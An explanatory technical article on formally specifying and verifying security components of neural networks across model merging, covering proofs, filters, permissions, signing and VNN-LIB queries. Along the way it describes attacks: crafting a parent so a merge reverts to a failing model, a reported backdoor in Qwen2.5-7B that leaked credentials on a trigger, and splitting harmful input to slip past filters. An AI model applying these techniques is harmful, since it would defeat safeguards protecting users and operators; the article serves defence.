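# Formal specification and verification of security-critical neural network components before and after model merging

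## What model merging does and what a formal guarantee says

Model merging combines the weights of several neural networks into one network. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and together they determine what a network computes. The original networks, called parent models, are usually versions of the same pre-trained base model that different people have fine-tuned (trained further) for different jobs. Arithmetic on their weights produces a merged model that takes no more computation to run than one parent and, with luck, has the skills of all of them. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes a technique that has moved from a niche to the mainstream of language-model development in about two years.

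Formal verification, which comes from hardware and software engineering, means stating a requirement precisely and then proving mathematically that a system meets it. For a network that classifies malware, a proof can establish that the network flags every input in a defined set, including inputs that nobody has tried. Such a proof concerns one particular set of weights. Merging produces a different set, so a developer who merges a verified model has to find out how much of the proof still applies.

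People merge components that have a security role. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, trained small language models as judges that gate individual steps of an AI agent, on criteria that include criminality and safety leakage. One of their baselines merged a judge trained on single responses with a judge trained on pairs of responses. At the best merge setting for each criterion, the merged judge had a macro-F1 (an accuracy measure that weighs both classes equally) of 89.8 for criminality and 87.1 for safety leakage, compared with 89.4 and 88.6 for the single-response judge alone. Neither change is large, but these scores are averages over a test set, so the merged judge could score about the same and still let through something the original stopped.

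### Combining weights

Write θ₁, …, θₙ for the weights of n parent models, each a long list of numbers in the same order. The plainest merge is a weighted average:

θ_merged = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + αₙθₙ, with α₁ + … + αₙ = 1.

The α's are the merge coefficients, and setting them all to 1/n gives the ordinary mean. A developer can use one coefficient per parent. Kim, Gouk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* that a developer can also use a separate one for each layer or even each weight.

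Task arithmetic starts from the base model instead. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, subtract the base weights θ₀ from a parent's weights to get its task vector, τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀, and then add scaled task vectors back to the base:

θ_merged = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ.

The λ's can be negative and need not sum to 1. If they do sum to 1, the formula reduces to the weighted average above. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, which reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. They also added task vectors from eight image-classification tasks. Merging pairs kept on average 98.9% of the specialised models' accuracy, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%. They chose the scaling coefficient by accuracy on held-out data, which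 is common practice but does not show whether a security property still holds.

Task vectors often change the same weight in opposite directions, and Song and Zheng describe two widely used remedies. TIES-Merging sets all but the largest entries of each task vector to zero, chooses the dominant sign for each weight, and averages only the entries with that sign. DARE sets each entry to zero with probability p and multiplies the remaining entries by 1/(1 − p), so that the expected contribution stays the same. Because DARE is random, merging the same parents with different seeds produces different networks, and a proof about one does not cover the others.

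All of this assumes that the networks' weights line up. Swapping two hidden units in a network, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, reorders its weights without changing what it computes, so networks trained from separate random starting points can't be expected to have their units in the same order. Qu and Horvath (2024) note in *Vanishing Feature* that merging such networks often produces a model that does no better than random guessing. Starting from a shared base model usually prevents this, because fine-tuning tends to preserve each unit's role.

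The theory of why merging works concerns the loss, which is a network's average error over data. Song and Zheng give a typical bound. For two fine-tuned parents and a loss function that is smooth with constant L, the loss of the averaged model exceeds the mean of the parents' losses by at most (L/8)·‖θ₁ − θ₂‖². The possible increase in loss is therefore small when the parents' weights are close, but the bound limits only the average error, so the merged model can still fail on individual inputs. Averaging the weights of two networks also does not, in general, give a network that computes the average of their outputs, because each layer multiplies what the previous layer produced, which makes the output nonlinear in the weights.

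### Low-rank adapters

The effect of that multiplication is easiest to see in adapters, which many people merge. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the base model's large weight matrix W₀ unchanged and trains a small correction to it. In the notation of *Compress then Merge* (2026), the correction is a product ΔW = BA, where W₀ is n × m, B is n × r, A is r × m, and the rank r is far smaller than n or m. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 adapter for it holds about 131,000.

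Two adapters allow two averages. One can multiply out the products first and average those, or average the B's and the A's separately and multiply afterwards. Shrink the matrices to single numbers and the difference is plain. Let the first adapter be 1·2 = 2 and the second 3·4 = 12. The average of the products is 7. The averaged factors are 2 and 3, and their product is 6. In matrix form, averaging the factors gives

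¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂) + ¼(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁).

Each adapter's own correction is scaled by 1/4, whereas averaging the products would scale it by 1/2. The second bracket holds cross terms, which multiply one adapter's B by the other's A, a combination nobody trained. The two averages differ by ¼(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂), so they agree if the adapters share either factor.

Both operations are in use. Averaging factors conveniently keeps the merged adapter at rank r. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) does it by default, and *Latent Merger* (2026) includes it as a baseline but warns that it is not equivalent to averaging the corrections. The loss in accuracy depends on the setting. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) merged adapters for eight image tasks both ways. Under task arithmetic, merging the factors gave 62.4% average accuracy against 74.1% for merging the products on the image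 model ViT-B/32, but 75.7% against 79.8% on the larger ViT-L/14. The paper attributes these gaps to the cross terms. *Mostly Reading* (2026) cautions that some measurements of this kind mix the effect of the cross terms with the plain loss of scale. With scale held equal, its own document-level adapters lost at most 0.035 of the open-book performance that merging is supposed to retain.

The result of averaging factors also depends on how each adapter is factored. If the first adapter is written as 1·2 and the second as 3·4, the averaged factors are 2 and 3, with product 6. If the first is written as 2·1 instead, the averaged factors are 2.5 and 2.5, with product 6.25, although neither adapter's behavior has changed. Gong and Xu (2026) tested five groups of trained rank-4 adapters and confirmed that rewriting an adapter in equivalent factors changed the merged update. Averages of the full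 products did not have this problem. A claim about "the average of two adapters" must therefore specify which average and, for averaged factors, which factors.

### What a specification claims

A specification for a network f has the form

for all x in X, f(x) lies in Y.

X is the input region, the set of inputs the specification covers, and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. An input in X whose output falls outside Y is a counterexample, and a single counterexample makes the specification false. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a minimal example in which f(x) = x, X is all numbers within 0.1 of 1, and the output must be at least 1. The input 0.99 is in X, but its output is 0.99, so the specification fails.

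A toy malware detector, small enough to check by hand, gives the later arguments about merging something to work on. It has one input x, which might be a scaled count of suspicious operations in a program, and it returns an alarm score. Between input and output sit two hidden units of the type called ReLU, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). With hidden weights (w₁, w₂) and output weights (v₁, v₂), the score is

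f(x) = v₁·ReLU(w₁x) + v₂·ReLU(w₂x).

The specification requires a score of at least 3 for all x in [1, 2]. The detector has three versions: a base model and two parents fine-tuned from it.

| Network | Hidden weights | Output weights | Score on [1, 2] | Lowest score | Meets the specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2x | 2 | no |
| Parent A | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 4x | 4 | yes |
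| Parent B | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 4x | 4 | yes |

Both parents clear the threshold with a margin of 1, the distance between their lowest score and the 3 that the specification requires. The base fails for every x below 1.5. Parents A and B compute the same function by opposite means: A does all its work in the first hidden unit and B in the second, so that either one is the other with its units swapped. They share a base, but the two units of that base are identical, and nothing in it settles which unit should take over the job. (The plain average of A and B breaks the specification that both of them meet.)

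### Proofs, verdicts and tests

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and tries to determine whether the network meets the specification. It can return three verdicts. "Proven" means that no counterexample exists. "Violated" comes with a counterexample, which can be checked by running the network on it. For the base detector, x = 1 is a counterexample, with a score of 2. "Unknown" means that the verifier reached neither conclusion, sometimes because it ran out of time and often because its estimates were too coarse. For example, if a verifier could establish only that parent A's score never drops below 2.5, it would have to return "unknown", even though the true minimum is 4 and the specification holds.

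A verifier is sound if it never reports a false specification as proven, and complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time. Both properties matter, since a program that answered "unknown" to everything would be sound but useless. Soundness matters more for security, because a false proof gives people a reason to stop looking for violations, while an unknown verdict means more work. Definitions of completeness vary. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) requires a complete verifier to produce a proof or a counterexample in finite time, whereas the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes completeness as the absence of false alarms. The two descriptions are compatible if every "violated" verdict must come with a genuine counterexample.

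Testing establishes less than a formal guarantee. If someone runs the detector on a thousand inputs between 1 and 2 and every score is above 3, they have learned only about those thousand inputs. Suppose that a detector had three more hidden units, enough to make the score drop below 3 on a stretch of inputs 0.0001 wide. A thousand inputs drawn at random would all miss that stretch about nine times in ten. That may be tolerable for ordinary reliability, since such an input will rarely turn up by chance, but an attacker who knows where the stretch is will send only inputs from it.

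Guided search does better than random sampling but can fail in the same way. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a benchmark whose specifications are all false, some of them with counterexamples planted where standard attack algorithms struggle to find them. The benchmark is meant to catch faulty verifiers, since any "proven" verdict on it probably indicates a bug. *SoundnessBench* (2024) explains that planted counterexamples are necessary because, when one tool claims a proof and no other tool can find a counterexample, there is no easy way to check the claim.

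In work on model merging, "certified" can refer to a statistical bound on average error. Kim and colleagues derive such bounds for merged models, including a language model with seven billion parameters, from as few as 100 examples. The bounds apply to new data from the same source and hold with a chosen level of confidence. They are useful, but a model can satisfy them and still fail on every input of one rare kind.

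A proof over a region may not hold for the network as deployed, because proofs commonly treat weights and scores as exact numbers, while hardware rounds them. Results can change with the precision or the order of the additions. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) constructs networks that exploit this to behave maliciously, swapping the predicted classes only in a particular deployment environment. Ordinary rounding error would be too small to overcome Parent A's margin of 1, but a network that met its specification by a millionth might violate it on a different chip.

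## Choosing which components to verify and which to keep out of the merge

Proofs take work, so a developer planning a merge should decide early which components need one. The strongest candidates are those whose failure alone would let an attacker through: a malware classifier that could pass a malicious file, an intrusion detector that could miss an attack, or an input filter that could let a forbidden request reach a language model. A safety adapter (a LoRA adapter trained to make a model refuse harmful requests) is also a strong candidate if nothing else checks the model's answers before they reach the user. A component that drafts summaries usually doesn't need a proof unless another program acts on the summaries.

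Some components that need a proof can't be verified. Verification requires a precise specification and works far better on small networks than on large ones. The malware classifier may have a precise specification and be small enough to verify. The safety adapter can't be verified, because nobody can write down the set of all harmful requests and because the adapter works only as part of a large language model. In such cases the developer can often change the design so that security depends on a smaller component.

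### Who might supply a bad parent

The developer should also write down who could damage the merge, because the defences differ. A careless publisher might release a parent whose fine-tuning has weakened its safeguards. A malicious one might build a parent to ruin the merge or to carry a backdoor into it. Someone else might replace an honest publisher's file in transit, and whoever runs the merge might use different coefficients or edit the result. The developer should note what each of these people knows about the base model, the other parents and the merge coefficients.

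That knowledge can be enough to control the outcome. Suppose that a developer averages two networks and that an attacker, who supplies one of them, knows the weights θ_A of the other. To make the merge come out as any network θ_target, the attacker solves

½θ_A + ½θ_bad = θ_target, which gives θ_bad = 2θ_target − θ_A.

In the toy detector, parent A has hidden weights (2, 0) and output weights (2, 0). An attacker who wants the merge to fall back to the base model, with hidden weights (1, 1) and output weights (1, 1), gets (0, 2) and (0, 2) from the formula, which are parent B's weights. B meets the specification by itself, so verifying the parents separately would not expose the attack. A small merge coefficient makes the attack easier to notice because the attacker's weights must differ more from A's. At a coefficient of 0.1, they must differ by ten times the change the attacker wants in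 the merged model.

### Three places to put a security function

A security function can be implemented in a small network outside the merge, in a part of the merged model that merging does not change, or in the merged weights as a whole.

| Placement | What a proof covers | What it assumes | After a merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate small network | Its outputs on its input region | Every relevant input passes through it, and the system obeys its verdict | The proof stands |
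| Frozen part of the merged model | The part's outputs for a region of hidden values | The layers before it produce only values in that region | The proof stands, but the developer must check the assumption again |
| Behaviour spread through the merged weights | The whole model's outputs on its input region | A verifier can handle the whole model | The developer needs a new proof |

A separate network requires extra computation and can evaluate only what the developer passes to it. Merging also doesn't improve it, so any improvement requires retraining and verifying it again. But the developer can merge everything else as often as they like.

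Freezing a network's final layers preserves proofs about those layers but may not protect the merged network as a whole. A developer might copy the final layers from one parent and average only the rest. The merge then changes the earlier layers, which produce the hidden values that the frozen layers take as input. Suppose the developer freezes parent A's output weights, (2, 0). The score is then twice the value of the first hidden unit, so a verifier can prove that the score is at least 3 whenever that unit is at least 1.5. In parent A the unit's value is 2x, which is at least 2 on [1, 2]. If the developer averages A's hidden weights with B's, the value becomes x, and at x = 1 the score is 2. The proof about the output weights is still correct, but its assumption fails for every x below 1.5.

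Keeping a safety adapter in its own file doesn't isolate it. If the developer merges a second adapter into the same layer, the layer multiplies its input by W₀ + BA + B′A′ instead of W₀ + BA. The safety adapter's weights are unchanged, but a proof about the base model with only that adapter does not apply to the model with both.

The effects of most safety training are spread through a language model's weights, and ordinary tests may not reveal the damage from a merge. In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports their warning that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections without reducing its performance on tasks.

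### A verified filter in front of an unverified model

The case for a separate filter rests on a short argument about composition, that is, about what a proof of one part implies for the whole system. Let g be a filter that accepts or rejects each input, and let M be a merged language model about which nobody has proven anything. The system S works as follows:

S(x) = M(x) if g(x) = accept, and S(x) = refusal if g(x) = reject.

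If a verifier has proven that g(x) = reject for all x in a region X of forbidden inputs, then S(x) = refusal for all x in X. This result does not depend on M's weights, so it holds for any M, including one produced by merging.

The conclusion is also limited to showing that no input from X reaches the model. It does not cover what the model does with the inputs that do reach it. A filter that rejected every input would also satisfy the specification, so a usable filter needs a second specification that requires it to accept a region of legitimate inputs.

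The argument also depends on how the developer connects the two parts. All input to the model must pass through the filter, and developers can easily miss this in an agent that reads web pages or files after the filter has approved the user's request. The filter and the model must also receive the same input. If the filter reads only the first 500 words of a document and the model reads all of it, an attacker can put the forbidden request after that point.

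Even with perfect connections, an attacker can look for harmful inputs outside X. Suppose parent A of the toy detector is the filter and blocks any program that scores at least 3. A's score is 4x, and the proof covers x from 1 to 2. A malicious program with x = 1.2 scores 4.8, so the filter blocks it. The attacker then splits the program into two files, each with half the suspicious operations. Each file has x = 0.6 and scores 2.4, so the filter accepts both, and the attacker reassembles the program after they pass. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover x = 0.6. Someone who spreads a forbidden request over several messages to a chatbot is using the same trick.

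One remedy is to reject every input not covered by a proof. A verifier could also prove that A scores below 3 for all x from 0 to 0.5, where its highest score is 2. A few lines of code could then reject any input outside [0, 0.5] and [1, 2], including both halves of the split program. But the code would also reject harmless programs with x = 0.6. In this toy case it makes the network redundant, since only inputs from 0 to 0.5 get through, and the code could check for that without a network.

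With hundreds of input features, the network is useful because a simple range check can't separate good inputs from bad ones. Checking the range of each feature still takes little compute, but the proven regions may cover so little of the real traffic that the system rejects most of its legitimate users. The problem is worse for text filters, such as the one in the safeNLP benchmark described in the next section. Their proven regions contain numerical vectors, not sentences, so an attacker who rewords a request may produce a vector outside them.

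A developer can also put a filter after the model. The filter then takes the model's outputs as its inputs, and an unverified model might output anything. So the proof must cover every possible output, or the code must discard any output outside the region the proof covers.

### Permissions in ordinary code

Some security rules can be enforced without a neural network. Suppose a language model proposes actions, such as reading a file or sending an email, and a conventional program carries them out. The program compares each proposal with a list of permitted actions and drops anything not on the list. Whatever the model outputs, the system either performs a permitted action or does nothing. The developer can verify this by checking the program alone, and no change to the model's weights can affect it.

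This guarantee assumes that the program is correct and that the model has no other way to act. The program must also get the user's identity from the login system, not from the model's output, because the output could name a different user and give the model that user's permissions. The list itself must be correct, and it has to restrict combinations of actions as well as individual ones. Otherwise, an agent that may read customer records and email anyone could send those records to a stranger without breaking any rule.

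A recent attack shows where such code would help. Help Net Security reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When the researchers ran the model through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, the model leaked a project's credentials once the backdoor's trigger appeared. If the operating system had denied the tool access to those credentials, the model could not have leaked them, whether or not anyone had found the backdoor. Microsoft and NVIDIA likewise recommend layered controls that an organisation can update quickly, including access restrictions, rate limits, input filters, output moderation and human oversight.

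Permission code can't detect whether an unfamiliar file is malware, because nobody can write that rule as a list. A reasonable approach is to implement rules in ordinary code wherever possible, and to use small verified networks, kept out of the merge, for judgements that can't be written as code. The merged model can then handle work where a mistake would not by itself breach security.

### Signed parents and provenance

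A proof about a network helps only if the deployed file holds the weights that the verifier examined. People usually check this with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. Changing a single bit of the file almost certainly changes the hash, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. Anyone who verifies a network should record the hash of its weights together with the specification and the version of the verifier.

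A hash identifies a file but not its publisher. To show who published the file, the publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The Coalition for Secure AI (2025) presents model signing as a foundation for trust between model producers and users, and NVIDIA has built it into the publishing process for all models in its NGC Catalog. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes, but not that the publisher is honest, that the training data were clean or that nobody has stolen the key. A malicious publisher can still produce a valid signature for a backdoored parent model.

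Signatures also help only if somebody checks them. When a researcher at the security firm Trail of Bits tested 25 popular package managers (programs that download and install other software), only two verified the integrity of every package. Files can also change after the check. RAND recommends isolating the storage that holds model weights, partly to prevent tampering.

*Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, introduced guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA that puts provenance checks before any testing. Help Net Security quotes its central advice, to "establish provenance before behavior". The companies explain that "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". They recommend using cryptographic signatures to confirm that a file matches the one its developer published, and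 recording the integrity of any unsigned model as an open risk. They also advise organisations to keep watching for new variants of a model and for changes to the repositories that distribute it.

That advice covers parents better than merged models. No earlier publisher's signature applies to a merged model, so whoever performs the merge has to sign it and keep evidence of where it came from. The guidance also leaves the model's behaviour to be checked by evaluation. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) describes a follow-up from December, Model Risk Bench, which combines shared risk definitions with evaluations and further training to reduce the risks they find. Such evaluations can reveal weaknesses in a merged model but can't prove that none remain.

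Developers have weaker evidence about parent models that are unsigned. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit compares two models' configurations, tokenizers and weights and scores whether they share an origin, which could help check a publisher's claim that a parent came from a particular base model. But the tool's first stage can classify two models as related because their architectures match exactly. That test is too coarse for merging, since separately trained networks can have the same architecture and badly misaligned weights. Cisco also acknowledges that the industry has no consistent definition of when one model derives from another. Even if two models share an origin, one could have been tampered with later.

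### Recording and repeating the merge

Signatures on the parent models don't prove that the merged file came from them, so the developer also needs a merge recipe complete enough for someone else to repeat the computation. It should contain the hashes of the base model and every parent, the merge method, the software version and the coefficients for each layer. If the method is DARE, it should also include the random seed. If the parents are LoRA adapters, it should specify whether the merge averages the factors or their products. It should also list any frozen parts, which the software should copy rather than average, because coefficients that don't sum to 1 would rescale them and rounding could change their last digits.

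A second party can then run the recipe on the same parents and compare hashes. If the hashes match, the published file is what the recipe produces from those parents, which rules out a secret edit or changed coefficients. The second party needs the parents' weights but doesn't have to trust whoever ran the merge.

A mismatch is harder to interpret because computers round the results of arithmetic. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Adding the weights of three parents in a different order can therefore change the last digit of a merged weight and, with it, the hash of the entire file. So the recipe must also fix the number format and the order of operations. This is manageable for a weighted average, which needs only one multiplication per parent and a few additions for each weight, but exact reproduction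 is harder for methods that factor large matrices.

If the hashes still differ, the two parties can compare the files weight by weight and accept small differences. But they then have to show that differences of that size can't matter, and an attacker could hide a change within the tolerance, so fixing the arithmetic is better where possible.

Signed parents and a reproducible merge don't guarantee that the merged model meets its specification. Suppose trustworthy publishers sign parents A and B, the recipe averages them with coefficients of ½, and an independent party reproduces the merged file bit for bit. Every check succeeds, but the merged detector still fails its specification at x = 1.

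### Cryptographic proofs that a computation ran as declared

Recomputation requires access to the weights, which a company may want to keep secret. Cryptographers have a tool for this, the zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. Maheri, Haddadi and Davidson (2025), in *TeleSparse*, apply a compact form of it, the ZK-SNARK, to neural networks. The owner of a network with weights W runs it on an input X, gets the output y and produces a proof that y = f(X; W). Anyone can check the proof using only X, y and the publicly known architecture. (Cryptographers call the checking program a "verifier", but it tries to establish nothing about other inputs.)

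Such a proof shows only that the owner has some weights that turn X into y. A dishonest owner could use different weights for each answer. To prevent this, the owner must first publish a commitment, a fingerprint that binds them to one set of weights, and each proof must refer to it.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype in which a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. It is designed to detect a provider that substitutes a cheaper model, or an attacker who tampers with the responses. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives measurements for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Preparing the commitment takes about 39 minutes, and it can then be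 used for roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads. Generating proofs takes about 72 times as much graphics processor time as running the model normally, and about 94 times as much under the heaviest load tested.

Because these proofs are so slow, a provider is unlikely to prove every answer, but an auditor could ask for proofs of a random sample after the provider has sent the answers. If the provider had used the wrong model for 5% of them, a sample of 60 would include at least one such answer about 95% of the time, since 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95. The proofs may also get faster. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, they have historically been many orders of magnitude slower than running the model, but researchers have narrowed the gap over the last two years.

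The model used in a proof may differ from the one people normally run. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the FlashProve team used a version of Maverick with 4-bit weights and integer arithmetic. The team compared it with 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference, and none matched the integer version's top choice at every token. Maheri and colleagues removed some of a network's weights, which cut proving time and memory by 46% to 67% and lowered accuracy by about 1%. Either change produces a different network, so a developer who had verified a specification on the original would have to verify it again.

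The software that makes and checks the proofs can have faults too. Trail of Bits, for example, exploited bugs in Google's code for a zero-knowledge proof about quantum computing and forged a proof of better results than Google's own. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is cryptographically sound, meaning that a cheating provider can't get a false claim accepted. But the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match, and the formal guarantees don't automatically extend to the fast checking program meant for everyday use.

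A cryptographic proof shows only how an output was computed. A provider could validly prove that the averaged toy detector returned 2 for x = 1, even though the detector had missed a malicious program. The method is more useful alongside formal verification. If a verifier has proven that a small filter meets its specification and the filter runs on someone else's server, the server's owner can prove that each verdict came from the verified weights. The client then knows that the specification applies to the verdicts they receive, provided that the commitment matches the verified file and both proofs use the same arithmetic.

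## Writing the security property as a formal specification

A security requirement usually begins as a sentence, such as "small edits must not hide malware". A verifier can't check this requirement until the developer defines in numbers which files are malware, what counts as an edit, how small an edit must be, and what it means to hide malware.

For the toy detector, suppose an analyst has a known malicious program with x = 1.5 and decides that a small edit changes x by at most 0.5. A program is hidden if its score falls below 3. The sentence then becomes

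for all x with |x − 1.5| ≤ 0.5, f(x) ≥ 3,

which is the specification on [1, 2] that parents A and B both meet. The 0.5 is a guess about attackers, and no verifier can check it.

### Guarantees around one input

The most common property in the research literature is local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular input x̂ cause only small changes in the output. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write it as

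for all x, if ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ.

The double bars denote distance. If distance means the largest change to any single feature, the input region is a box centred on x̂. For classifiers, people often replace the second half with "x gets the same class as x̂".

A detector can be locally robust and still wrong. If it misses the malicious program x̂ and is robust around x̂, it also misses every slightly edited copy. A bound on the output, such as f(x) ≥ 3, avoids this problem because it specifies which outputs are correct, while local robustness only compares the outputs for nearby inputs.

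Both kinds of specification cover only the neighbourhood of x̂. Researchers usually repeat the check for many test inputs and report the percentage that pass. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) argues that this percentage means little in security, because the data keep shifting and an attacker can choose samples unlike anything in the test set. The paper proposes properties that hold for all inputs.

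### Guarantees for every input

Chen and colleagues write F(x) for the score and call an input malicious if F(x) ≥ 0. Their simplest property is monotonicity in a feature j:

for all x and x′ that agree on every other feature, if xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ, then F(x) ≤ F(x′).

One of their classifiers detects web pages that secretly mine cryptocurrency on visitors' computers. Such pages tend to run many background threads, so the score should never fall as the number of threads rises. Monotonicity stops attackers from hiding malicious content by adding harmless content, however much they add. A specification that covers only a box around a known sample would miss a large addition. But attackers can still remove content, and splitting a program into two files can lower its score even if the detector is monotone.

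Some features cost an attacker almost nothing to change, such as the length of a profile description on a spam account. For these, Chen and colleagues define stability:

for all x and x′ that differ only in feature j, |F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ c.

Whether a given c is useful depends on the classifier's scores. A related property, high confidence, requires that any input classified as malicious with probability at least 0.98 stays classified as malicious when the attacker changes its low-cost features. If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function, a probability of 0.98 corresponds to a score of about 3.9. For the mining detector, the researchers set c = 0.1, so one change can lower a score of 3.9 only to 3.8, well above zero. For a detector of Twitter spam accounts, they set c = 8, which would allow a fall from 3.9 to −4.1. As these bounds suggest, when trained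 only for stability, the mining detector also had the high-confidence property, but the Twitter detector did not.

They also define a version of robustness for all inputs, which they call the small neighbourhood property:

for all x and x′, if |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ ε·σᵢ for every feature i, then |F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ c·ε.

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of feature i. We divide by it because one feature may be a ratio between 0 and 1 and another a count in the thousands. With the settings for Twitter accounts, ε = 0.1 and c = 50, changing every feature by a tenth of its standard deviation can move the score by at most 5. The last property, redundancy, forces the attacker to change features from several groups at once.

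The researchers chose features partly based on market prices, which they collected from 6,125 posts offering Twitter accounts on an underground forum. Accounts whose names had at most four characters cost $1,598 on average, compared with $298 for longer names. They therefore treated name length as cheap to change only at five characters or more. Accounts with more followers also cost more, so the researchers required that the score not rise as the follower count increased.

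Enforcing global properties reduces accuracy somewhat. With all five properties enforced, the Twitter account detector caught 81.6% of spam accounts, down from 87.0% for a standard model without guarantees, and its false alarm rate rose from 2.3% to 2.4%. With four properties enforced, the mining detector still caught every malicious page in the test set, but its false alarm rate rose from 0.3% to 3.2%. These verified classifiers are collections of if-then rules, not neural networks. When the researchers attacked ordinary neural networks trained on the two Twitter datasets, they found counterexamples to every property they tested. A network with no negative weights is monotone by construction, but the one they tested caught 78.3% of spam accounts, compared with 86.4% for an unrestricted network.

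Monotonicity, stability and robustness also share a loophole, since a classifier that gives every input the same score satisfies all three. A developer should pair them with at least one specification that requires a high score for some inputs.

### A query describes a counterexample

Most verifiers accept specifications in VNN-LIB, the query language of the annual VNN-COMP competition. A VNN-LIB query describes a counterexample, so to prove that every input in X has an output in Y, the developer writes the conditions for an input in X whose output lies outside Y. If the verifier finds such an input, it reports the query as satisfiable, and the specification is false. If it shows that no such input exists, it reports the query as unsatisfiable, and the specification is proven.

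In the current version of the language, a file opens with a line giving the version number. For the toy detector, the rest is:

```
(declare-network detector
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 2.0))
(assert (< Y[0] 3.0))
```

The first three lines declare a network that takes one number and returns one number. Counting starts at zero, so X[0] is the only input and Y[0] the only output. The next two lines confine the input to [1, 2]. The last line asserts that the score is below 3, which is the negation of what the developer wants to prove. For parent A, whose score is 4x, the query is unsatisfiable. For the average of A and B, whose score is 2x, a verifier could return X[0] = 1 with a score of 2.

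The developer has to reverse the output condition by hand, which Cordeiro and colleagues list among the language's weaknesses. If the developer forgets and writes (>= Y[0] 3.0) in the last line, a broken detector that scores every program 0 would make the query unsatisfiable, and the developer would take that result as proof that the property holds. Reversal also turns "and" into "or". If the score must be at least 3 and at most 10, a counterexample is a score below 3 or above 10.

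The network is stored in a separate file from the query, normally in ONNX format. As long as the merged model has the same inputs and outputs as its parents, the developer can use the same query file for all of them. If the query file's hash is the same before and after merging, nobody has weakened the specification between the two checks.

### What version 2.0 adds

VNN-LIB 1.0 could describe only one network with one input and one output. It also had no formal grammar, and Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) report in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that verifiers read incompatible variants of it. Queries also became longer as networks grew. In an example from Cordeiro and colleagues, one line of mathematics about a classifier with 792 inputs takes a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. The malware benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* has about 4,000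 inputs, so a box around one file needs about 8,000 bounds.

Daggitt (2025) announced VNN-LIB 2.0 on 14 December 2025 in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. In May 2026, Roy and colleagues published its formal foundations, which give every query a precise grammar and meaning. They encoded both in Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Queries can now express much more, but they are still long because the language remains a low-level format.

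Each input and output now has a numeric type. A type such as float32 requires the verifier to model the rounded arithmetic that the network actually uses. Choosing real, as in the toy query, lets the verifier treat the arithmetic as exact, but the proof may then not hold on real hardware.

A query can also refer to values inside the network, which lets a developer check the assumption behind a proof about frozen layers. In the earlier example with parent A's output weights frozen, the first hidden unit had to be at least 1.5. To check this, the developer adds a line to the network's declaration, between the input and the output:

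```
(declare-hidden Z real [2] "hidden")
```

The word in quotation marks is the name of the hidden values in the ONNX file. The developer then replaces the assertion about the score with (assert (< Z[0] 1.5)). The new query is unsatisfiable for parent A, but for the merged model the verifier can return x = 1. VNN-LIB matches inputs and outputs by order but hidden values by name, so the developer would have to edit the query if a merging tool renamed the layers.

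For merging, the most useful addition is that one query can cover several networks. Two declarations describe how they relate. With equal-to, both declarations refer to the same model file, so the query can compare two runs of one network. This is what monotonicity needs:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A real [1])
  (declare-output B real [1]))
(declare-network f_copy
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C real [1])
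  (declare-output D real [1]))
(assert (<= A[0] C[0]))
(assert (> B[0] D[0]))
```

A counterexample would be a pair of inputs in which the larger one gets the lower score. If the model had more features, the query would also assert that the two inputs agree on all the other features.

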